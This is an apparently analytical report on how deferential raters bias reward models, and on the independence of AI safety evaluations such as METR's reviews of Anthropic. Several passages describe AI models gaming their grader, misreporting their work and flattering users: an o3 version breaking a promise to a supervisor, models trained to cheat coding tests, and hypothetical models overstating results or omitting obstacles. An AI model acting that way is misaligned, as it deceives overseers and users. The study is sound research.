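The estimate of eight points is also uncertain. Suppose the share of wrong choices varies between raters with a standard deviation of 15 points. Each group's average then has a standard error of 15/√100 = 1.5 points. The estimate combines four such averages, so its standard error is 1.5 × √4 = 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14 points.

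At the end of the experiment, the company should ask raters what they think the reviewer prefers, to see who noticed the hint. If only 60% noticed it and it had no effect on the rest, an average effect of 8 points across all raters would mean an effect of about 13 points (8/0.6) among those who noticed.

Outside researchers would find such a test hard to run. Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues (2021), in *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments*, explain that random assignment is awkward on open crowdsourcing platforms, where workers can choose between versions of a task or take part twice. A labelling company can avoid both problems because it decides who gets which task. But if its raters may discuss the task in a shared chat, it should assign whole teams to each experimental group. Teammates tend to answer alike, so each extra teammate adds less information. With teams of ten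 and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' results, the company would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many raters to get the same precision as it would by assigning raters individually.

Suppose the client's usual reviewer likes friendly answers, and the client buys 20,000 labels of this kind each month. Hiding the labels from her would cut the share of wrong ones from 38% to 33%, which means 1,000 fewer errors a month. If the lost coaching costs the company $4,000 a month, each prevented error costs $4. Having experts recheck every label at $3 each would instead cost about $8 for each error found, since 38% of the labels are wrong.

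Hiding the labels therefore looks like the better first step, but the 95% confidence interval for the five-point reduction runs from about one to nine points. If the true reduction is below about 2.5 points, rechecking is cheaper per error, so a company planning to do this work for years would have good reason to repeat the test with more raters before choosing.

If raters had followed the reviewer's taste just as closely when she couldn't see their labels, the company would do better to stop telling them what she likes than to hide their labels from her.

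## How a shared bias in labels enters a reward model

A labelling company that doesn't run such a test delivers its labels, and the client trains a reward model on them. The harm from errors in the labels depends on whether the errors are random or shared. The worked examples below use invented numbers because none of the studies described here measured how much raters' deference to a superior affected a real reward model. But researchers have found a related bias, a preference for answers that agree with the user, in both preference labels and reward models.

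### Adding the expected answer to the formula

To allow for deference, split each response's score in the Bradley–Terry formula in two. Let q be the true quality of a response, and let c be the extra credit raters give it because they think a superior wants an answer like that:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(q(A) − q(B) + c(A) − c(B))))

Suppose that in the canal example the correct answer, A, is truly 1 unit better than B, so 73% of raters would choose it if nothing else mattered. But the raters have learned that their reviewer likes friendly answers, so they give B 1.5 extra units for being friendly. The gap becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and only 38% choose A.

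The reward model gives each response a single score, so its best fit to the labels rates B half a unit above A. More labels narrow the confidence interval around this wrong value. With 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval for A's score minus B's runs from about −0.9 to −0.1. With 10,000, it runs from −0.54 to −0.46, even further from the true value of 1.

Careless raters do much less damage. If there is no cue and 30% of the labels are coin flips, the share choosing A is 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 66%. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.67. This is smaller than the true gap, but the model still scores A higher, and more labels would rightly make the client more confident that A is better.

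The difference grows when the client trains a chatbot against the reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an ideal case in which training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the response's reward score and λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original probabilities. The table uses λ = 0.25 and equal starting probabilities for A and B.

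| Labels | Raters who choose A | Gap the reward model learns | How often the trained chatbot writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and careful | 73% | 1 | 98% |
| 30% coin flips | 66% | 0.67 | 94% |
| Cue worth 1.5 units for B | 38% | −0.5 | 12% |

Strong training exaggerates whatever gap the reward model has learned, so it nearly makes up for the coin flips. With the cue, however, that gap favors the wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues also show that a chatbot is less affected if it already usually gives the right answer. If it wrote A 99% of the time before training, it would still do so about 93% of the time afterwards.

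Perhaps only some raters care what the reviewer likes. If A were better by 1 unit, about 65% of raters would have to follow the cue before most labels favoured B. If A were better by only 0.2 units, 15% would be enough. A moderately deferential workforce would therefore get the obvious comparisons right and the close ones wrong. When the client spot-checks a batch, it might well look only at the obvious ones.

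### Why averaging keeps the shift

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes the general argument using a different cause of bias, the psychological strain of labelling distressing material. Suppose strain affects a fraction f of the labels and raises the probability of choosing one kind of response by δ in those labels. The average probability across all labels then rises by f × δ, however many labels the client buys. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the probability in those by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.12 units where there should be none.

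This can happen even if each rater works alone, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. If colleagues also tend to give similar ratings, the client's estimates are less precise than they look. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and the resulting estimates are only about as precise as those from 48 independent raters.

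The usual check on a reward model would not detect the shift. Clients test whether the model predicts labels held out of its training, but if the same raters produced those labels, the test contains the same bias. In the canal example, a reward model that picks B matches 62% of the held-out labels. A model that correctly picks A, the better option, matches only 38%, so the client would reject it.

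The algebra also applies to deference, because it doesn't depend on why the raters shifted. But the paper offers no evidence that strain, let alone deference, has biased any real reward model, and its values for f and δ are only illustrations. The paper proposes an audit, which had not yet been carried out, that would give models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how quickly and how strongly the answers validate the user's feelings. A positive result could not show that strained raters were the cause, and the audit would not detect a reviewer's preference for friendly history answers.

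The paper also points out that an AI model that judges responses in place of people can pass its biases on to the model it trains. A client that replaced its deferential raters with a judge trained on their old labels could therefore keep their bias.

### Majority votes and the Dawid–Skene method

Clients often ask several raters about the same pair and take the majority's answer. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018) note in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* that this kind of aggregation needs enough responses and a mostly reliable crowd. With the cue, the crowd is no longer mostly reliable. When each rater has a 38% chance of choosing A, a majority of three picks A 32% of the time, a majority of five 28%, and a majority of 101 less than 1%. With the coin flips instead of the cue, the same majorities are right 73%, 78% and more than 99.9% of the time.

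A better method gives more weight to raters who seem more reliable. The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed one in 1979 for working out patients' true responses from recorded answers. It usually starts by assuming the majority's answers are true. It then estimates how often each rater gives each answer when a particular answer is true, uses these estimates to work out the likely answers again, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

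A model that estimates each worker's errors can overturn a wrong majority. *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018) applies a related model to photographs. Most workers had labelled one street scene "inside city", but the model had learned from other pictures that two of them tended to confuse the categories, and it correctly inferred "street". It failed on another photograph because it had too little evidence about the workers who labelled it.

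The method assumes that raters' responses are independent of one another once the true answer is given, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. That assumption fails when raters all favor the answers they think the same reviewer would like, because they then tend to make the same errors.

Suppose five raters label 200 pairs. On 100 ordinary pairs, each rater is right 90% of the time. On the other 100, the friendly response contains an error. Four raters still choose it 90% of the time to suit the reviewer, while the fifth ignores the reviewer and is right 90% of the time. Over all 200 pairs, each of the four is right half the time and the fifth is right 90% of the time. But measured against the majority, the four appear to be right 90% of the time and the fifth only 52%. The Dawid–Skene method would therefore treat the most accurate rater's answers as random guesses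 and give them almost no weight. Further rounds would hardly change this, because the four mostly agree with one another.

Outside information can break this circularity, and Jin and colleagues describe versions of the method that also use gold questions. If the client knew the answers to 20 of the pairs in which the friendly response is false, it would see the four raters get about two right each and the fifth about 18. If it drew its gold questions from the ordinary pairs, all five would score about 90% and it would learn nothing about deference. The useful gold questions are those where the correct answer conflicts with what the superior seems to prefer. Raters also mustn't recognise them, because a rater who knows that a question tests accuracy may stop deferring on it.

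### Agreement rises while accuracy falls

If a share p of raters choose A, two randomly chosen raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². In the canal example, this formula gives the following figures as the cue favouring B gets stronger.

| Strength of the cue for B | Raters who choose A, the better response | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 61% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 53% |
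| 2 | 27% | 61% |
| 3 | 12% | 79% |

As the cue gets stronger, agreement first falls, because the cue cancels out the evidence, and then climbs well above where it started. A client that saw 61% agreement could not tell whether the raters were honest or were following a cue worth 2 units. A client that saw agreement rise from 53% to 79% over several weeks of reviewers' corrections would probably think the contractor's work had improved.

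Removing the raters who disagree with the majority makes the data worse. Suppose 70 of 100 raters follow a cue worth 3 units, the other 30 ignore it, and 30% of all labels favour A. The company drops the 20 raters who agree least often with the majority, nearly all of whom are among the 30 who ignore the cue. The share of labels that favour A falls to 20%, while agreement between two random raters rises from 58% to 69%. Crowdsourcing platforms typically delete every response from a worker they remove, according to Jin and colleagues, so the company would also lose those raters' correct labels on all the other pairs.

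The same thing can happen one pair at a time. NVIDIA kept the three labels that agreed most closely out of as many as five. If raters only chose between A and B, at least three of five labels would always match, so the three kept would all be the majority's choice. This would strengthen whichever answer most raters already favored. With honest raters, A's share of the labels would rise from 73% to 88%, which is why the practice looks sensible, but with the 1.5-unit cue it would drop from 38% to 28%.

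### Labels that favour agreeing with the user

Researchers have looked for shared bias in real preference data, mostly in the form of model sycophancy. In an early and influential study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then predicted the raters' choices from these features, using a formula much like Bradley–Terry.

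Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature moved the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points from 50%, which corresponds to a cue of roughly 0.24 units. A cue of that size would lower A's share in the canal example only from 73% to 68%. It could change the outcome of close comparisons, but it is far weaker than the 1.5 units assumed above.

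In a second test, Sharma and colleagues paired a helpful correction with a persuasive endorsement for each of 266 common misconceptions. Crowd-workers, who were not allowed to look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model behind Claude 2, a chatbot that Anthropic released in 2023, scored the persuasive falsehood higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Some kinds of sycophancy grew during reinforcement learning against this reward model, but using it to pick the highest-scoring of several answers made two kinds less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model cannot have been its only source.

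Shapira and colleagues later worked out when biased labels produce a biased reward model. It depends on the average log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. A few agreeing responses that nearly all raters reject can therefore outweigh many that raters slightly prefer. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeing response on nine pairs but only 5% do on a tenth, the log-odds add up to 9 × 0.20 − 2.94, or about −1.1, and the reward model favours correction on average.

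They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On about 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When they had a chatbot write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the rest. The reward models' mistakes were concentrated on particular questions, so an average over all the questions would have hidden the problem.

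Other recent work mostly supports this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that the preferred responses in several datasets are more validating and less direct, and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers. A reward model can also exaggerate a bias in the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests for this by adding a feature to responses and comparing how much it affects people's and reward models' preferences. If it affects the reward model more, better labels alone may not solve the problem.

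The finished models show a similar pattern, though its cause is less certain. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Before post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, the models mostly did not drop a stated answer when the user objected. Every version tested after post-training showed this behavior. Post-training also includes imitation of example answers, so preference labels may not be the cause. They also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

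### Pleasing the user and pleasing the employer

None of this shows raters deferring to the people who pay them. In the misconception test, the crowd-worker was not the user who held the false belief, and nobody varied what an employer seemed to want. A worker who picked the persuasive falsehood may have believed it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might also favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user or because the rater shares the user's mistake. They conjecture that a shared mistake matters most when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses. In either case, the rater would give the same label even if no superior saw it.

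Deference to an employer can also reduce sycophancy, as it would for the OpenAI contractors who were training ChatGPT to flatter less. A chatbot's sycophancy, or lack of it, is therefore poor evidence of whether its raters deferred.

The two biases also reach the reward model differently. The user's opinion is usually written in the prompt, so a reward model can learn to prefer whichever response agrees with that particular user. The client's wishes aren't in the prompt, so a reward model can learn them only as preferences about traits of the responses, such as warmth, length or hedging, and then apply those preferences to everyone. A cue that isn't reflected in the text has little effect. For example, if raters believed that the reviewer favoured whichever response appeared on the left, and the company shuffled the order, their bias would add mostly random error to the labels.

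This makes deference to the client harder to correct afterwards. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. That requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is difficult to build. Penalising deference to the client would be harder, because the client would have to know which of its apparent tastes the raters had followed and how much of each it actually wanted.

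*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) limits what a reward model can learn by having it score responses only by combining ratings on a written rubric. This gives it less capacity to absorb a bias that depends on something the rubric leaves out. The researchers also tried a version in which desirable behaviour could never lower the score and undesirable behaviour could never raise it. They checked for bias by measuring how much a model's rating of the same poem or proof changed when the user approved or disapproved of it. In the canal example, a rubric would help if the cue were irrelevant, such as a favourite phrase of the reviewer's. It would help much less with friendliness, which the client does want. The rubric would include friendliness, and the reward model would correctly count it as positive but give it too much weight.

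### Models that learn what the judge wants

So far the chatbot has only acquired a habit of writing friendly answers, because those scored well. It might instead learn to work out which answers its judge scores highly and write those, much as a deferential rater does with a superior. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the judge keeps favoring the same kind of answer.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model was influenced more by its users' preferences or by those of its grader, the automated process that scored its work in training. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which described a grader that favored one style of computer code and users who preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences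 swapped. If each copy wrote code in the style it believed the grader favored, then the grader's supposed preference was influencing it more than the users' was.

They applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Later stages sided more with the grader, on average, over 14 coding tests. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

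In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish the task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading documents that said the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat, but believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it cheat much less often.

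The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method mostly identified which of these each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader more than their unmodified versions did. However, the main finding comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The grader was automated, and nobody tested a reward model built from human labels.

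If the result carries over to such reward models, a biased judge could do more harm than the Bradley–Terry example suggests. A chatbot with a fixed habit gives friendly but wrong answers to the kinds of question where the labels rewarded them, and retraining it on corrected labels should gradually weaken the habit. A chatbot that predicts what the judge prefers could extend the bias to questions that no rater saw. It might learn from corrected labels only that the judge now prefers accuracy, and it could return to friendly but wrong answers whenever it predicted that a different judge was scoring it.

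A client could look for this by adapting the same test to a chatbot trained on human preferences. One copy would learn from invented documents that the judge prefers friendly answers and users prefer accurate ones, and the other would learn the reverse. If the first copy then gave the wrong date for the canal much more often, the client would know that correcting the old labels was not enough.

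## Evaluation reports written for people with a stake in the result

A preference label records only a choice, but someone writing a report also decides what to mention and how strongly to word it. People who write about the safety of an AI system usually work for the company that built it, or need that company's permission to see the evidence. Documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and outside evaluators give direct evidence of what some of these writers found and what they published, but contain very little about their motives. The calculations below use invented numbers unless a source is named.

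### Who commissions a report and who can change it

Developers commission most of the written evidence about their own models. The consequences an author might face for reporting a bad result depend on the kind of report.

| Kind of report | Who commissions it | Who can change it | What an unwelcome finding could cost the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | The developer | The evaluator's managers | Standing with colleagues whose launch it delays |
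| Risk report | The developer | The developer, which decides what the public version contains | For the company, tighter safeguards or slower development |
| Incident report | Usually the developer | The developer, unless an outsider investigates | Blame, if the author's own team made the mistake |
| Outside assessment | The developer, by inviting the evaluator | The evaluator, though the developer may redact it | Future access to the developer's models and data |

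The last column lists what an author could reasonably fear, not penalties that anyone has documented.

Rights to edit can change even between the same two organisations. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. A year later, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claims about misaligned models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), using only the company's internal report. They say Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the researchers say its comments led to minor changes but altered no conclusions.

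A company's veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because an author may soften a sentence before the company sees it. METR (2026) made its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report easier to check by publishing the original alongside a second version, which took into account changes Anthropic was planning, and explaining the differences in an appendix. Readers can see what changed after the company responded, but not what the reviewers had already decided against writing.

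Companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that these filters had been off for eleven months of chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered all this moderately good news, presuming that the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Outsiders can't test that presumption, but somebody at Anthropic did write down the bad news about the filters, and nobody above them removed it.

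### A warning that OpenAI overruled

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

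OpenAI's standard tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model were concerned about a change in its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but no launch test that measured sycophancy. It had to weigh the testers' doubts against good results on everything else. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

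Suppose 10% of updates make a model too sycophantic, and testers feel that something is off with 75% of those updates and 25% of the others. Their doubts about an update then triple the odds that it is sycophantic, raising the probability from 10% to 25%. Suppose also that user trials go well for 90% of sycophantic updates, because people enjoy being agreed with, and for 70% of the others. If the trial is otherwise independent of the testers' impressions, a good result multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7 and raises the probability to 30%. A manager who lets the trial outweigh the testers' doubts is reassured by a result that should make her slightly more worried.

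Withheld warnings also mislead the manager. Suppose the same testers mention only a third of their doubts because they expect her to be annoyed. A warning still triples the odds that the update is sycophantic, but silence is now much weaker evidence that it is not. If the testers were frank, hearing nothing would lower the probability of a sycophantic update from 10% to under 4%. With reluctant testers, it falls only to about 8%, so a manager who thinks they are frank will underestimate the risk by more than half.

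At OpenAI, at least some of the testers' doubts reached the people who made the decision, who gave them too little weight. A safer way to send warnings would not have corrected that. The testers may also have held something back. "Slightly off" could be a softened version of a stronger objection, but it could equally be an accurate description of a vague impression. The testers' own notes, if they kept any, might settle this. A blunt note followed by mild wording at the launch meeting would suggest softening.

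The simplest explanation for the launch is that OpenAI lacked information, because nobody had measured sycophancy or named it as the problem. Haste may have contributed, though OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline. The account comes from the company that made the decision and doesn't include any tester's own version of events.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even if user trials look good and the only evidence is a qualitative doubt. This gives testers more influence, but it may also make them more hesitant to raise doubts, because a casual remark can now delay their colleagues' work.

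California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. A tester's concern that a chatbot has become too flattering would probably not qualify as such a danger. Even a tester whose concern qualified would find it hard to prove retaliation if managers stopped inviting them to test new models.

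### What Anthropic's August report left out

Outsiders can rarely compare what a company publishes with what its staff write privately, but METR could do so with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was significantly speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

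The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twofold acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation.

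METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a securities filing the same week, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had apparently crossed it already.

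Anthropic's public sentence agreed with its private central estimate, but left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. If the estimate were 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, for example, there would be a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2, which "not yet" hardly conveys. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, but readers of the public version couldn't adjust for this because they didn't have the estimate.

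Honest disagreement could explain much of the understatement, so it does not prove that the writers were trying to please anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Even after the investigation, METR's staff were not unanimous, and they would not have been surprised by a rate of either 1.3 or 3 times the historical one.

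Anthropic's staff also had less information in August than METR had by the end of October. According to Mowshowitz, adding the newest internal models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But this gap in information can't explain why the public version sounded more certain than the private one, since the same company produced both at about the same time. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain it well either. An exact figure might help a competitor, but "roughly two" would have revealed little more than "not yet by a factor of 2".

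Deference could explain the number only if the authors had some idea which number their superiors wanted. A number below 2 kept the company under its own threshold, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research was speeding up. In a September essay, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and gave AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. An author eager to please could have argued for a higher or a lower number. Successive drafts of the report would be much better evidence. If an early draft had "roughly two" and a manager changed it, the authors hadn't deferred, and the manager introduced the distortion.

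Staff at Anthropic have also given estimates that were probably too high. In a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*, a critic suspected that they had inflated their own speed-ups, which had a median of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users of AI. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. They voted with emoji reactions, which colleagues can normally see, so later voters may have followed earlier ones. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Someone can also sincerely feel 12 times faster at writing code while the company's models improve only twice as fast, because a quickly written experiment may still have to wait for a training run.

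### How far METR depends on Anthropic

The reliability of METR's verdict on the August report depends on METR's access and independence. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

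METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

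Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Commercial secrecy is a believable reason for these redactions, because details of how a company trains its models are valuable to competitors. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason. METR saw the redacted evidence and could tell whether it was commercially sensitive or just embarrassing, so the more a reader trusts METR, the less the redactions should worry them.

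Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that, to be trusted, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free tokens, the units in which companies measure the use of their models. METR acknowledges on its home page that it has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

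In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke whatever authority METR has there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Refusing payment does not remove these ties, and an evaluator may also soften a finding to spare a friend, much as people in the laboratory studies kept bad news from strangers who had no power over them.

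METR's record gives some reason for confidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that Anthropic's February argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The review also cited METR's own work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access a few months later, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. METR also doesn't depend on a single company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But a reputation for harshness could make all four less willing to work with METR.

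The November finding is a weaker test of METR's independence than it seems. Amodei had already warned publicly about acceleration, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so the company may not have minded the finding much. METR's agreement that catastrophic risk was low suited the company better, and readers have to take more of that judgement on trust.

Publishing the evidence would reduce the need for trust. Before the assessment came out, Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies find it much harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators when evaluators explain their evidence and methods. She acknowledged that perfect openness is impossible. When METR investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published its methods but not its prompts. Outsiders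 can examine the benchmark analysis in the Anthropic assessment but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR.

### AI systems as report writers

METR used most of its free tokens for data analysis, so AI models, presumably Anthropic's own, helped analyse the evidence about Anthropic. An AI model has no career to protect, but its training may have rewarded reports that please the reader. The tests on o3 suggest that training can make a model follow what it believes its grader rewards, though those tests mostly involved coding, not written reports.

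Suppose a developer asks a model to invent a better training method and write up the result. The new method hardly improves on the old one, but the model reports a clear success.

A model might overstate a result because it misread its own data, because it imitated the confident style of published papers, or because its training had rewarded reports of success. Only the last resembles deference. A researcher could begin to separate these causes by giving a fresh copy of the model the raw results, described as someone else's work, and asking for a summary. If the copy overstated the results just as much, the model probably couldn't judge the data or always wrote that way. If the copy's summary was accurate, the original model could tell the results were weak, and something about reporting on its own task had changed what it wrote.

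A model could also mislead by leaving things out. Suppose a missing file keeps it from finishing part of a task, and its report doesn't mention the file. The developer then adds an instruction to report any obstacles, and the model usually does so in later tasks.

The model could evidently notice obstacles, so lack of information probably isn't the whole explanation. It may not have realised that the reader wanted to know about a missing file, or it may have learned in training to make a report look complete. The effect of the instruction to mention obstacles doesn't show which, because the instruction is also a cue about what the operator wants. A model trying to please the operator would follow it as readily as one that had misunderstood its task.

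### Telling an AI judge what its operator hopes to find

Developers also use AI models as judges, for example to decide whether another model behaved safely in a recorded conversation. The brand-name experiment with Gemini and Claude showed that a label on a text can change an AI judge's preference, but it did not show whether a judge is biased towards the result its operator hopes for.

A company could test that directly by giving the judge the same conversation twice, with different prompts, and comparing the verdicts. In one prompt, the company would mention that the team hopes to release the model this week, and in the other, that the team hopes to find problems before a competitor does. This is easier with an AI judge than with a human one, because a human would remember the conversation, while an AI can start each run afresh.

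Suppose the company does this with 400 conversations. The judge rates 70% of them safe when the prompt says the team hopes for a release and 62% when it says the team hopes to find problems. The judge rates 40 conversations safe only under the first prompt and 8 safe only under the second, a difference of 32 conversations, or 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 5 to 11 points. It would have been about 1 to 15 points if the company had used a separate set of 400 conversations for each prompt.

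A shift of this kind could still come from a reasonable inference. The judge might assume that a team about to release a model has already fixed the obvious problems, and so treat the team's hope as evidence. To check, the company could add a third prompt that gives the same evidence without expressing hope, such as a note that the model has passed all its earlier tests. If that note moved the verdicts just as far, the judge may only have been drawing an inference. The judge may also recognise the experiment as a test and show less bias than it does in ordinary work.

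Asking more copies of the same judge would not help, because they would share the bias. But an operator can hide the result it hopes for from an AI judge more easily than a manager can hide hers from her staff, by leaving it out of the prompt. The wording can still reveal it, as in a request to "confirm that this model is safe." The judge may also infer it if the conversation shows that the model under test belongs to the company running the evaluation.

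## Paying for honest answers when the truth is unknown

A manager who can't hide her hopes from her staff can try to pay them more for an honest answer than for the one she seems to want. This is fairly easy if she can check the answers, and much harder if she can only compare them with other people's answers. Most of the evidence on such payments is mathematical. The experiments below used online workers or AI models, and none tested raters who were afraid of a superior.

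### Bonuses for gold questions

The simplest rule pays raters based on their answers to gold questions, for which the client already has approved answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that cannot see how carefully a rater works. The company estimates the rater's care from n gold questions and pays a base wage, plus a fixed bonus if the estimate clears a threshold.

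Adding gold questions makes the test for the bonus more precise. But once careful work nearly always passes, a rational rater can relax a little and still expect to pass. Their care then falls towards the threshold, where the result is uncertain again. Liu and colleagues show that with n gold questions, this uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), whereas it would shrink exponentially if the rater's care never changed.

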